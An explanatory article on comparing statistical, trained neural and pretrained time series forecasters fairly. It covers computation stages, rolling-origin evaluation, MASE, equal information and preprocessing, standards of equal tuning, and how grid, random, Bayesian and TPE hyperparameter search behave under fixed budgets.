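# Comparing deep learning, statistical and pretrained forecasters fairly: tuning budgets, training and inference cost, and the reporting of compute

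## Three kinds of forecaster and where each spends its computation

Time series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from past values recorded at regular intervals, as when retailers forecast sales or grid operators forecast electricity demand. Forecasting models fall into three kinds. A statistical forecaster, such as exponential smoothing or ARIMA, has a few parameters, and users normally fit it to each series separately. A trained network is a neural network that learns from scratch on the dataset it will forecast, usually from all the series together. A pretrained forecaster is a neural network that its developers have already trained on many other series, so users can apply it to new data immediately. Much of the literature calls it a time series foundation model.

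Statistical, deep learning and pretrained forecasters use computation at different times, and the same people don't always run it. A user runs every ARIMA fit, for example, but the developer of a pretrained forecaster trains the model long before the user downloads it. Anyone comparing accuracy or cost therefore has to decide which computation to count.

### A retailer with 100,000 products

A retailer might forecast daily sales for 100,000 products. Each product's sales record is a series, with one number per day for three years, or 1,095 numbers. Each forecast covers the next 28 days, a length called the horizon. The series may come with covariates, which are other variables such as prices, promotions and holidays. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, includes a similar public dataset, Walmart's sales from the M5 forecasting competition,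 as 30,490 daily series with a 28-day horizon.

A model forecasts from a limited stretch of the product's recent history, called its look-back window. A 56-day window covers eight weekly cycles but, for most of the year, does not include the previous Christmas.

Parameters are the numbers that a fitting procedure estimates from data, and hyperparameters are the settings that somebody chooses beforehand. The simplest form of exponential smoothing shows the difference. It keeps a running level of sales, which it updates each day by

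$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1},$$

where $y_t$ is the day's sales, and it forecasts that every coming day will equal the latest level. The weight $\alpha$ and the starting level are parameters. The decision to leave out a trend and a weekly cycle is a hyperparameter. In a neural network the parameters may number in the millions, and the hyperparameters include the network's width, its look-back window and its learning rate, which sets the size of each correction during training.

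The retailer must also decide how many models to fit. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) writes the local and global options as two equations. A local model forecasts series $i$ as $F(Y_i, \theta_i)$, using only that series and its own parameters $\theta_i$. A global model forecasts the same series as $F(\mathcal{Y}, \Theta)$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the whole dataset and all series share the parameters $\Theta$. The retailer would therefore fit 100,000 sets of parameters with local models, but only one with a global model.

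### The five stages

A forecaster can use computation at five stages:

1. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large collection of other series, before it meets the user's data.
2. Hyperparameter search, in which the user tries several settings and keeps the best. One training and validation run with one setting is a trial.
3. Fitting, the estimation of parameters on the user's own data, which for a network means training.
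4. Forecasting, the step from recent history to predicted values.
5. Refitting, the repetition of fitting, and sometimes of the search too, as new observations arrive.

Forecasting software long supported only some of these. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020) describes a Python library with one function to fit a model and another to predict. A third function can update fitted parameters without refitting the whole model. In *Beyond Fit & Predict*, Király, Angelim and colleagues argue that this scheme does not suit pretrained forecasters, because it forces pretraining, zero-shot use and fine-tuning into functions meant for local models. The workarounds can leak data into an evaluation. Király and colleagues propose adding a separate pretraining phase to the interface.

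### Exponential smoothing and ARIMA

ETS (error, trend, seasonality) is a family of exponential smoothing models that differ in whether and how they include a trend and a seasonal cycle. Once the form is chosen, software estimates the smoothing weights and starting values. *7.6 Estimation and model selection*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, describes doing this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable.

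An ARIMA model has three orders, $p$, $d$ and $q$. It replaces the series by its day-to-day changes $d$ times over, then predicts from the last $p$ values and the last $q$ forecast errors. Nobody could choose these by hand for 100,000 products, and Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, published algorithms that select the form automatically for both families. The textbook's section *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R* sets out the ARIMA procedure. Repeated statistical tests of whether the series keeps to a stable level determine $d$, which can be 0, 1 or 2. A stepwise search then moves through nearby values of $p$ and $q$ and keeps the pair with the lowest AICc, an information criterion:

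$$\mathrm{AICc} = -2\ln L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}.$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the fitted model, $k$ the number of estimated parameters and $n$ the number of observations. A better fit lowers the criterion and extra parameters raise it. The search for orders is a hyperparameter search, although it is usually hidden inside the fitting function. It needs no separate validation data, but it does need a fit for every candidate. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) uses a grid of twelve exponential smoothing forms. For the retailer, such a grid means 1.2 million small fits.

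When those fits happen depends partly on the software. Borchert, Salinas and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, used implementations of ETS and ARIMA that estimate parameters at prediction time, so every request for a forecast also refits the model. The models themselves do not require this. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, fitted each model once, on at most the latest 200 training observations, and then applied it to later history without re-estimating the parameters. Katz distinguishes three options at each review: re-estimate the parameters under the existing form, select a new form, or leave the model alone. The computation ARIMA needs in a comparison depends on which option the experimenters chose and how much history they used. Shchur and colleagues cut the history to 1,000 steps to avoid long run times.

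### Gradient-boosted trees

Comparisons often also include gradient boosting, which is neither statistical in the above sense nor a neural network. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the trees before it. The XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost libraries all implement this method.

A tree takes a row of features as input, so the user must first convert each series into rows. Jerome and Simon give XGBoost past values going back two seasonal cycles (48 steps at most), the mean and standard deviation over recent windows, and the position in the seasonal cycle. For daily sales with a weekly cycle, this means the last 14 days' sales and windows of 3, 7 and 14 days. They fit the model to a single series, whereas Zanotti trains one model on all products and adds identifiers for store and category.

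Both the features and the trees have settings to tune. Shchur and colleagues choose the data transformations by grid search, which tries every combination on a list. The model is then fitted once for the whole dataset. These models commonly forecast recursively. The model predicts tomorrow's sales, the prediction is added to the features as if it were an observed sale, and the model then predicts the day after, so a 28-day horizon takes 28 rounds.

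### Networks trained on the target data

A trained network needs less feature preparation, as Zanotti notes, but has more hyperparameters. To train one, the retailer cuts windows out of all 100,000 series. Each window has perhaps 56 days as input and the following 28 as the target. The network forecasts those 28 days, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This repeats over thousands of batches of windows.

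Each setting in the hyperparameter search normally requires a complete training run. Borchert and colleagues ran most of their networks at three sizes and with three look-back windows, which already makes nine trials per architecture. Methods such as Bayesian optimisation use the results of earlier trials to pick the next setting.

Once training ends, a forecast takes only a forward pass, a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns the look-back window into predicted values. Each day's new sales enter the window, but the parameters don't change until the retailer trains the model again. Zanotti describes the retraining schedule by $r$, the number of new observations between trainings. Over a test year of 364 days, $r = 7$ gives 52 trainings and $r = 364$ gives one. His experiments keep the hyperparameters fixed at every retraining. Repeating the hyperparameter search each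 time would multiply the computation needed for retraining by the number of trials.

### Pretrained forecasters, zero-shot and fine-tuned

*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) defines a time series foundation model as a large model, pretrained on series from many domains and frequencies, whose learned representations carry over to new datasets without retraining. In zero-shot use, the retailer downloads the model, passes in each product's history and gets a forecast. According to Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the real operational change is that an organisation gets forecasts without training or selecting a model itself.

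The retailer's sales history can then influence the forecast only through the look-back window. Jerome and Simon varied the amount of training data for the classical models from 2% to 100%, but ran each zero-shot model once per dataset, since its error cannot depend on data it never trains on. Each zero-shot model did receive the history before each test window, up to a limit of 2,048 observations for Amazon's Chronos-Bolt and 512 for Salesforce's Moirai. The retailer's three years of daily sales would fit within Chronos-Bolt's limit, but Moirai's would cut them to about seventeen months.

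A zero-shot user thus directly spends computation only on forecasting, and the amount depends on the network's design as well as its size. Most of these models divide a series into patches, short segments that the network processes as units. According to Laglil and colleagues, TimesFM predicts one patch of future values at a time and feeds it back as input for the next, while Chronos 2 fills in all the future patches together. A long horizon can therefore take several passes through TimesFM but only one through Chronos 2.

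Fine-tuning continues the training on the retailer's own data. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA trains a matrix $B$ of size $d \times r$ and a matrix $A$ of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ and $k$, and uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. This reduces the number of trainable values from $dk$ to $r(d+k)$, or from a million to 16,000 when $d = k = 1{,}000$ and $r = 8$. The user can add $BA$ into $W$ after training, so forecasting takes no more computation than before.

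Fine-tuning also brings back stages that zero-shot use avoids, such as finding good hyperparameters and deciding whether to fine-tune again later. Laglil and colleagues had to set a learning rate, a batch size, a maximum of 4,000 training steps and, for LoRA, a rank and a scaling factor. For Chronos 2, they set the learning rate ten times lower under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Hyperparameter search | Fitting | Forecasting | Refitting |
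|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, ARIMA | None | Form or orders, for each series | Each series, usually at forecast time | Short calculation | Usually with every forecast |
| Gradient-boosted trees | None | Features and tree settings | Usually all series together | Often one round per future step | On a schedule |
| Trained network | None | Architecture, look-back window, learning rate | All series together | Forward pass | On a schedule |
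| Pretrained, zero-shot | By the developer | None | None | Forward pass or passes | None |
| Pretrained, fine-tuned | By the developer | Learning rate, steps, LoRA rank | Further training on the target data | Forward pass or passes | Optional |

### Training, validation and test periods

To compare these models, the retailer divides its history by date. The models learn from the training period. The retailer then uses the validation period to choose hyperparameters or models and the test period for a final measurement, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) sets out. In the simplest arrangement, the last 28 days are the test period and the 28 days before them are the validation period. The retailer divides by date because, if it drew test days at random, a model could learn from Wednesday's sales and then "forecast" Tuesday's.

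A single test month is weak evidence because, as Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin*, one outlier or sudden shift in level can make a poor model beat a more suitable one. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from successively later cut-off dates. At each cut-off, the model receives only earlier data and forecasts the full horizon. The experimenter then averages the errors across all cut-offs. The training data may grow with each step (an expanding window) or keep a constant length (a fixed window).

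The number of cut-offs is also a decision about computation. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 for datasets with fewer than ten series, but only one for datasets with more than 2,000, where errors are already averaged over many series. Under that rule, the retailer's data would get a single cut-off, so all its test forecasts would share the same season and promotions. Zanotti instead moves the cut-off one day at a time through a year of sales. Experimenters also need to report whether they refit at every cut-off. Shchur and colleagues refit their trained networks at each one, which multiplies the computation spent on training them, while the zero-shot models still need no training.

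### The seasonal naive baseline and the measurement of error

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last observed seasonal cycle. For daily sales with a weekly cycle, the forecast for next Tuesday is last Tuesday's figure, and a 28-day forecast repeats last week's figures four times. The method has no parameters to estimate and needs almost no computation, so it is the natural baseline for any model that needs more.

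It also supplies the unit of measurement. An error of five units is trivial for milk and enormous for garden furniture, so a plain average over products would mostly reflect the best sellers. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, which divides a model's average error by the average error of a naive forecast on past data. Their naive forecast repeats the previous observation. Shchur and colleagues, like Jerome and Simon, put the seasonal naive method in its place. For one series with $T$ past observations, horizon $H$ and a seasonal cycle of $m$ steps, this seasonal version is

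$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}.$$

Suppose the past sales are 10, 20, 14 and 22, with a cycle of two days. The seasonal naive method would have missed the third day by 4 and the fourth by 2, so the denominator of the MASE is their average, 3. A model forecasts 13 and 23 for the next two days, and actual sales are 12 and 25. Its errors of 1 and 2 average 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The seasonal naive forecasts for the same two days, 14 and 22, have errors of 2 and 3 and a MASE of 0.83. The seasonal naive method doesn't always score exactly 1, because the denominator comes from past errors and the numerator from errors in the test period.

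The measure works poorly for products that rarely sell. If past sales barely change from one cycle to the next, the denominator approaches zero and the ratio becomes very large. Zanotti also objects that absolute errors reward a forecast of the median. When a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sale is zero, so a model can score well by always forecasting zero sales. He uses a scaled measure based on squared errors for this reason.

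MASE measures the error of a single predicted value per day. To set safety stock, a retailer needs a forecast of the level that sales will stay below with a given probability, and a quantile loss is used to score that kind of forecast. At the 90% level, the loss for a forecast ten units too low is nine times the loss for one ten units too high.

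## What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose the retailer with 100,000 products tests a pretrained forecaster against ETS, and the pretrained forecaster has the lower error. The obvious conclusion is that the pretrained forecaster is the better method. That conclusion rests on six premises:

1. Both methods saw the same information.
2. The experimenter prepared the data equally well for both.
3. Both received comparable tuning.
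4. The test data were new to both.
5. The gap in error is larger than chance would produce.
6. The experimenter states any difference in cost.

A comparison can violate any of these conditions and still produce a table of errors that looks normal. The experimenter decides on information, preparation and tuning before any model makes a test forecast, and published benchmarks handle all three unevenly.

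### The same information

Statistical models often see less history than the models they compete with. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built *GIFT-Eval*, a public benchmark of 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. They gave ARIMA, ETS and Theta one day each per dataset on a 96-core server, and cut every series to 1,000 steps to fit that limit. For the pretrained forecaster Moirai, they searched for the best history length among 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps. Shchur and colleagues made the same cut to 1,000 steps in fev-bench, while Chronos-2 could read up to 8,192 steps and TimesFM 2.5 up to 16,000.

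The cut is necessary to limit run time, because the software tries many parameter values for each candidate ARIMA or ETS model and passes through the whole series each time.

How much the cut matters depends on the frequency of the data. The retailer would lose only 95 of its 1,095 days. For hourly data, 1,000 steps is about six weeks, too short to show a yearly cycle, whereas 16,000 steps is about 22 months. Based on the lengths that Shchur and colleagues list, the median series is longer than 1,000 steps in 53 of their 100 tasks. They also capped the seasonal cycle of the statistical models at 200 steps. A day of five-minute data has 288 steps, so these models could not represent a daily cycle in the seven five-minute tasks.

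The cut is defensible if the question is how statistical models perform under a time limit, since a user with the same limit might do the same. It doesn't tell anyone how accurate they would be with the full history. One simple control would be to limit the pretrained forecasters to 1,000 steps as well and see how much of their lead remains. (History length is also a hyperparameter, and tuning it can change a ranking.)

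Covariates are the other common source of unequal information. Shchur and colleagues ran Chronos-2 with and without covariates on 42 tasks where the covariates change over time. Its skill score, the average percentage by which it reduced error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, was 47.0% with covariates and 40.9% without. Most of the other pretrained models in the benchmark cannot use covariates, so part of Chronos-2's lead over them on these tasks comes from extra information. That is an advantage for users who have covariates, but it is not evidence that Chronos-2 forecasts better than those models from a series' past values alone.

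Sometimes the extra information is hidden in the code. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, a position paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, tested two well-known networks, iTransformer and PatchTST, on power output from 137 solar plants. The original iTransformer uses calendar features such as the time of day, and the original PatchTST does not. Moretti and colleagues ran each network both ways and measured the mean squared error:

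| Calendar features | iTransformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks | 0.197 | 0.196 |
| Neither network | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| Only iTransformer, as originally designed | 0.197 | 0.225 |

Anyone comparing the original designs would find iTransformer 12% more accurate. With equal inputs the two are nearly level.

### Data prepared equally well

Preparation means transforming a series before giving it to the model and reversing the transformation on the forecast. Differencing, for example, replaces daily sales of 100, 120 and 115 with the changes +20 and −5. This helps when the level of a series drifts. A simple network trained on sales of around 100 may forecast badly once sales reach 300, but the daily changes may still be similar.

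Some models preprocess the data internally. ARIMA differences the series, and PatchTST rescales each look-back window by its own mean and spread. If a benchmark applies only simple scaling, other models go without the kind of preprocessing that these two have built in. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) call this structural preprocessing bias in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*

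To measure it, they took about 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series from the M4 forecasting competition. They built 16 pipelines by switching four transformations on or off: a Box-Cox transformation (which compresses large values), seasonal differencing, first differencing and scaling. They ran 11 models through every pipeline, about 5.1 million experiments in total, and kept the hyperparameters fixed so that only the preparation changed. The table gives the average MASE for seven of the models. The last column gives each model's average with the single pipeline that worked best for it over the whole collection.

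| Model | No preparation | Scaling only | Best of 16 pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| Chronos-2, pretrained on synthetic series only | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 2.48 |
| XGBoost | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.16 |
| Multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network | 31.88 | 4.86 | 2.21 |
| Informer, a transformer network | 106.75 | 5.51 | 2.25 |

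With scaling only, the multilayer perceptron's error is more than twice that of ETS. With the best pipeline for each, their errors differ by 0.03. XGBoost goes from well behind ETS to slightly ahead.

Each model has to get a preprocessing pipeline that suits it, chosen by the same procedure. Giving every model the same pipeline would not solve the problem. Box-Cox plus first differencing lowers XGBoost's MASE to 2.18, but it raises the error of N-BEATS, a neural network, above $10^{24}$, because reversing the Box-Cox step magnifies bad forecasts exponentially.

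Padilha and colleagues also report that choosing the best pipeline separately for each series lowers errors by 27% to 87%, a much larger effect. This is an upper bound because they chose using the test errors, which no forecaster has in advance. The lowest of 16 noisy errors will look good even if all 16 pipelines are equally suitable, and the 24,000 quarterly series have only eight test values each. A model whose errors vary widely between pipelines gains most from such a choice. The multilayer perceptron's average rank improves from 7.58 under scaling to 4.88, the best of all 11 models, but some of that improvement is luck. The best-pipeline column above has the same flaw, but it is much milder because one choice covers thousands of series. A fair version would choose each pipeline on a validation period and tune the networks, whose fixed settings may have made them less accurate.

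### Differences that pass for implementation details

Moretti and colleagues think researchers overlook design choices such as preparation, inputs, and whether a network is local, global or hybrid. A hybrid network shares most of its parameters across all series but gives each series a few of its own. Papers often don't mention this, so readers have to find it in the code.

On hourly electricity use by 321 customers, they ran iTransformer and a network called TimeMixer in both global and hybrid form. iTransformer had the lower squared error in both cases, 0.154 against 0.180 as global models and 0.139 against 0.151 as hybrids. But the released TimeMixer is a hybrid, with series-specific parameters, and the released iTransformer is not. A researcher who compared the two as released would get 0.151 for TimeMixer and 0.154 for iTransformer, and would wrongly rank TimeMixer first.

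They also removed the component of iTransformer that relates the series to each other and put a plain feedforward layer in its place. The error hardly changed on three of four datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on the solar data. On weather data, where the 21 series record different physical quantities, a separate linear regression for each series had the lowest squared error of ten models, but not the lowest absolute error.

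Moretti and colleagues conclude that experimenters must hold everything else constant if they credit a result to one component. They propose a model card on which developers would record the look-back window, the scaling, the covariates and which parameters the series share.

They consider the objection that testing complete systems has served machine learning well. The ImageNet image-recognition benchmark and the M forecasting competitions both drove progress without isolating components. They reply that such results are brittle and don't show why a system won. I would frame the reply in terms of what "method" means in the original inference.

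A retailer choosing software only needs to know which complete package forecasts better, but a researcher who says that a new attention mechanism caused the improvement needs a controlled comparison. The experiments show that rankings can reverse, but they cover four datasets, long horizons and no pretrained forecasters, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Four standards of equal tuning

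*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) lists among the literature's persistent flaws unequal tuning, in which researchers tune their new architecture but run its competitors on default or unspecified settings. Few people would defend this practice, but equal tuning can reasonably be defined in at least four ways.

| Standard | Question it answers |
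|---|---|
| Defaults against defaults | Which method is more accurate for someone who installs it and changes nothing? |
| Equal trials | Which is more accurate after the same number of attempts at finding good settings? |
| Equal computing time or money | Which gives the lower error for a fixed budget? |
| Each method at its practical best | Which is more accurate when competent users of each have done their usual work? |

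Comparing models at their default settings misleads when a little work would close the gap. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting under interventions, first tests regression models such as XGBoost with default settings and only the covariates for the day being forecast. Adding past values and other features raises their skill scores by 7 to 9 points, which brings XGBoost level with Chronos-2. XGBoost still trails several newer models, so the benchmark's conclusions stand. The gain is somewhat inflated because the experimenters picked the best variants on the test set.

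Defaults have also counted against neural networks. In a study by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, eight statistical methods beat popular machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly series. A reader commenting on Gelman's blog post about the study, *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, objected that it often left the machine learning methods on default settings and applied the preprocessing that worked best for one of them to all of them. The statistical methods included the six most accurate methods from the competition that supplied the data.

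"Default" means different things in different packages. The usual automatic ARIMA function searches for good orders for each series, whereas XGBoost's defaults are fixed values.

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials favours methods with slow trials, because they get more computing time. Aksu and colleagues gave each deep learning model 15 trials on each of their 97 configurations, or 1,455 trials per model. Shchur and colleagues found that training and forecasting for 100 series took a median of 1,114 seconds with the network DeepAR and 3 seconds with LightGBM. At those speeds, 15 trials would take more than four and a half hours with DeepAR and 45 seconds with LightGBM. These estimates are rough, because the measured times include refitting DeepAR at every cut-off. Fifteen trials also explore two hyperparameters fairly well but eight very thinly.

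**Equal time or money** shifts the advantage to methods whose trials use less of either. In one hour, at the same speeds, LightGBM could complete 1,200 runs and DeepAR three. If DeepAR needs ten trials to find a workable learning rate, it will lose with a one-hour budget but might win with ten hours. Time on a CPU is also hard to compare with time on a GPU, which is a reason to convert both to money. For a pretrained forecaster, evaluators must also decide whether to count the developer's pretraining.

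An equal time limit also has to be enforced. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own system, Orcetra, which automatically selects and tunes models for tabular data. With a stated limit of 60 seconds, it had won on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon. But Orcetra checked the elapsed time only before starting a new model and never interrupted a running one. It took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also chose its models by their scores on the test data.

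Zhang and Zhao then reran a subset of the datasets with an enforced limit, equal shares of the machine and a separate validation set. Orcetra's share of wins on that subset fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what one of three equally good systems would get. Choosing on the test data accounted for 4.8 points of the fall, and unequal computation for most of the rest. The data were tabular, not time series, but a forecasting comparison could go wrong in the same way.

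One standard is to compare **each method at its practical best**. Forecasting competitions come closest to this, because entrants prepare their own methods. The comparison is misleading when one side puts in more effort or knows its tools better. A software vendor might spend three weeks on its own network and an afternoon on ETS, and sincerely describe both as well tuned. The standard also sets no limit on effort, so the winner may be a system that the retailer could not afford to reproduce.

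### Is the choice of standard arbitrary?

The four standards answer different questions, and the person who will use the result usually has one of those questions in mind, which gives the experimenter a reason to choose one standard over another. A shop with one analyst and no time to experiment needs to know how methods perform with default settings. A grid operator whose forecasting errors cost millions will pay for expert tuning and should look at each method's practical best. An experimenter who chooses the standard after seeing the results could still pick whichever one makes a favoured method win, so it helps to fix the standard beforehand.

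Experimenters can also compare methods at several budgets instead of one. *TabPack* (2026), which introduces a deep learning method for tabular data, plots accuracy against tuning or training time, averaged over 17 datasets and three runs. Plots like this show whether one method leads at every budget and, if the curves cross, at what budget the better choice changes.

Under any standard, experimenters still have to choose which hyperparameter values to search, and a list that suits one network may omit values another needs. The best they can do is publish the ranges and check whether the selected settings sit at the edges, which would suggest that the ranges were too narrow.

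### Statistical baselines at full strength

Hyndman argues that comparisons should use statistical baselines at their practical best, and that papers on pretrained forecasters often don't. He asks whether the baselines kept "the same advantages (ensembling, proper cross-validation)" that they had in the studies that established them as strong. He cites a 2024 article by the forecasting researcher Christoph Bergmeir, which by his account found that papers often implement statistical benchmarks poorly, select them narrowly or leave them out. Some papers remove the ensembling from a classical method before comparing it with a new model.

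Ensembling here means averaging the forecasts of several models. If actual sales are 100 and two models forecast 90 and 114, their errors are 10 and 14, but their average, 102, is off by only 2. The gain is rarely so large, and there is none when both models err equally in the same direction. Cross-validation means choosing between models by their errors on several held-out stretches of past data. Careful statistical forecasters routinely do both, so a baseline without them is weaker than what a competent user would run. This criticism applies to Aksu and colleagues, whose five statistical baselines include no ensemble.

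The best answer from developers of pretrained models is a result in fev-bench, although Shchur and colleagues did not write it as a reply. Most of them worked at Amazon, where the Chronos models come from. They included SCUM, an established ensemble of statistical models. Its MASE skill score was 16.4%, better than ARIMA alone at 11.6% or ETS alone at 2.3%. Ensembling helped, as Hyndman would expect, but Chronos-2 scored 35.5%, and even the older Chronos-Bolt scored 26.5%.

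The ensemble did not run at full strength because it used 1,000-step histories and capped seasonal cycles. It also exceeded a six-hour limit on four tasks, where Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive score. Those failures cannot explain the gap, because even halving the seasonal naive error on all four tasks would have raised the ensemble's overall score to only about 19%.

The effect of the shortened histories is harder to rule out. When Shchur and colleagues gave each group of frequencies equal weight, which increases the influence of monthly, quarterly and yearly data, the ensemble's win rate under a quantile loss rose from 45.5% to 52.7%. Series at those frequencies are short enough to escape the cut, so the win rate may have risen because the cut had hurt the ensemble at other frequencies, or because statistical models suit such data better. Chronos-2 still had a win rate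 of 90.8% under the new weights, so truncation is unlikely to account for its whole lead. Running the ensemble on full histories for the 53 tasks with long series would show how much of the lead is due to truncation, but it would require the long run times that led to the cut.

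## Hyperparameter search under a fixed budget

Anyone who wants to tune two forecasters equally has to decide how to search for good hyperparameters and how much searching to allow. The tuning budget is the limit on that search, measured in trials, device-hours or money.

Saadallah, Andó and Orosz (2026), in *A Meta-Knowledge-Augmented LLM Framework for Hyperparameter Optimization in Time-Series Forecasting*, write the problem as

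$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mathrm{Train}(\mathcal{M}_\lambda, \mathcal{D})}\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_\theta, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{val}})\big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is one setting of all the hyperparameters, $\Lambda$ is the search space, $\theta$ is the parameters that training produces, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the validation period. The formula contains an expectation because training is partly random, so the same setting gives slightly different errors on different runs. A trial usually trains the model once, so it gives one noisy measurement. Calculating the error of an untried setting exactly requires training the model.

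### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of the listed values, so each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of trials. Four learning rates, four network widths and four look-back windows make 64 trials, and a fourth hyperparameter with four values raises that to 256.

Random search draws every hyperparameter at random from a chosen range on each trial. It has an advantage over grid search when only one or two hyperparameters matter much. A grid of three learning rates by three widths uses nine trials but tests only three learning rates, whereas nine random trials would test nine different ones.

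Random search with $k$ trials finds at least one good configuration with probability $1-(1-q)^k$, where $q$ is the share of the search space that is good. If the best tenth of the space counts as good, this probability is 41% after 5 trials and 79% after 15.

Neither method uses the results of earlier trials. Zhang, Laptev and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-supervised learning for fast and scalable time series hyper-parameter tuning* that both keep searching the whole space even when the good settings clearly lie in a small part of it.

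### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results to choose the next trial:

1. Run a few trials at random.
2. Fit a surrogate model, which is a cheap statistical model that predicts the validation error from the hyperparameters.
3. Score many untried settings with the surrogate and pick the most promising.
4. Run that trial, add its result to the data and return to step 2.

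A common surrogate is a Gaussian process. For each untried setting it gives a predicted error $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is larger for settings unlike any tried so far. The usual score is expected improvement. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, writes it as

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) = \int_{-\infty}^{y^*} (y^* - y)\, p(y \mid \lambda)\, dy,$$

where $y^*$ is the error to beat, normally the lowest so far. Every possible error below $y^*$ contributes the size of the improvement times its probability. If the surrogate's prediction is a normal distribution, the integral becomes

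$$\mathrm{EI} = (y^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y^* - \mu}{\sigma},$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function and $\varphi$ the density of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the retailer's best MASE so far is 0.85, from a small network. The two candidates are a slight variation on that network and a much larger one unlike any tried so far.

| | Small network | Large network |
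|---|---|---|
| Predicted MASE, $\mu$ | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Standard deviation, $\sigma$ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of any improvement | 84% | 34% |
| Expected improvement | 0.0108 | 0.0115 |
| Training time | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Expected improvement per minute | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |

For the large network, $z = (0.85 - 0.87)/0.05 = -0.4$, so the expected improvement is $-0.02 \times 0.345 + 0.05 \times 0.368 = 0.0115$. The large network will probably be worse, but it could be much better, and its expected improvement is slightly higher than the small network's. Choosing it over the small network is exploration rather than exploitation.

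The last row divides the improvement by the minutes each setting takes to run, which reverses the choice. This is sensible when the budget is in hours, but a search guided by improvement per minute may leave slow settings untried, even if one of them is the best.

### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

Optuna, a widely used search library, offers a form of Bayesian optimisation called the tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE. According to *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), TPE models the settings given that the error was low or high, whereas a Gaussian process models the error given the setting.

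TPE sorts the finished trials by validation error and splits them into a small good group and the rest. It fits a probability density $l(\lambda)$ to the good settings by placing a bell curve on each one and averaging the curves, and fits a second density $g(\lambda)$ to the others. It then draws candidates from $l$, 24 by default in Optuna, and runs the one with the highest ratio $l(\lambda)/g(\lambda)$.

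Bayes' rule shows why the ratio is useful. If a share $\gamma$ of trials counts as good, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \lambda) = \frac{\gamma\, l(\lambda)}{\gamma\, l(\lambda) + (1-\gamma)\, g(\lambda)},$$

which rises with $l/g$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a setting where $l$ equals $g$ has a 10% chance of being good, and one where $l$ is three times $g$ has a 25% chance.

This score is the probability of an improvement, regardless of the improvement's size. Watanabe therefore describes TPE as exploitative, meaning that it tends to search near settings that have already worked. By the same criterion, the retailer would train the small network next. "Tree-structured" refers to hyperparameters that exist only when others take certain values, such as the width of a third layer, which exists only if the network has at least three layers.

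### When a Bayesian search is mostly random

TPE cannot fit its densities until some trials have finished. According to Optuna's documentation, the sampler draws settings at random until ten trials have finished, unless the user changes that number. In Optuna's source code, completed trials and trials stopped early both count towards the ten, and the good group is a tenth of the finished trials, rounded up.

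With these defaults, a search of 5 trials is purely random, even if it is reported as "Bayesian optimisation with Optuna". In a search of 15 trials run one after another, the first ten are random and TPE chooses the last five. The good group contains one setting for the eleventh trial and two for each of the remaining four. Forecasting benchmarks have used both budgets.

Defaults differ between libraries. In NNI, another tuning library, TPE starts with 20 random trials, so a 15-trial search would be entirely random, though the documentation suggests lowering the number for short searches. Defaults also change between versions. Watanabe had to switch on an option in Optuna 4.0.0 to model the hyperparameters jointly, but the current version does so by default when there is one error measure to minimise.

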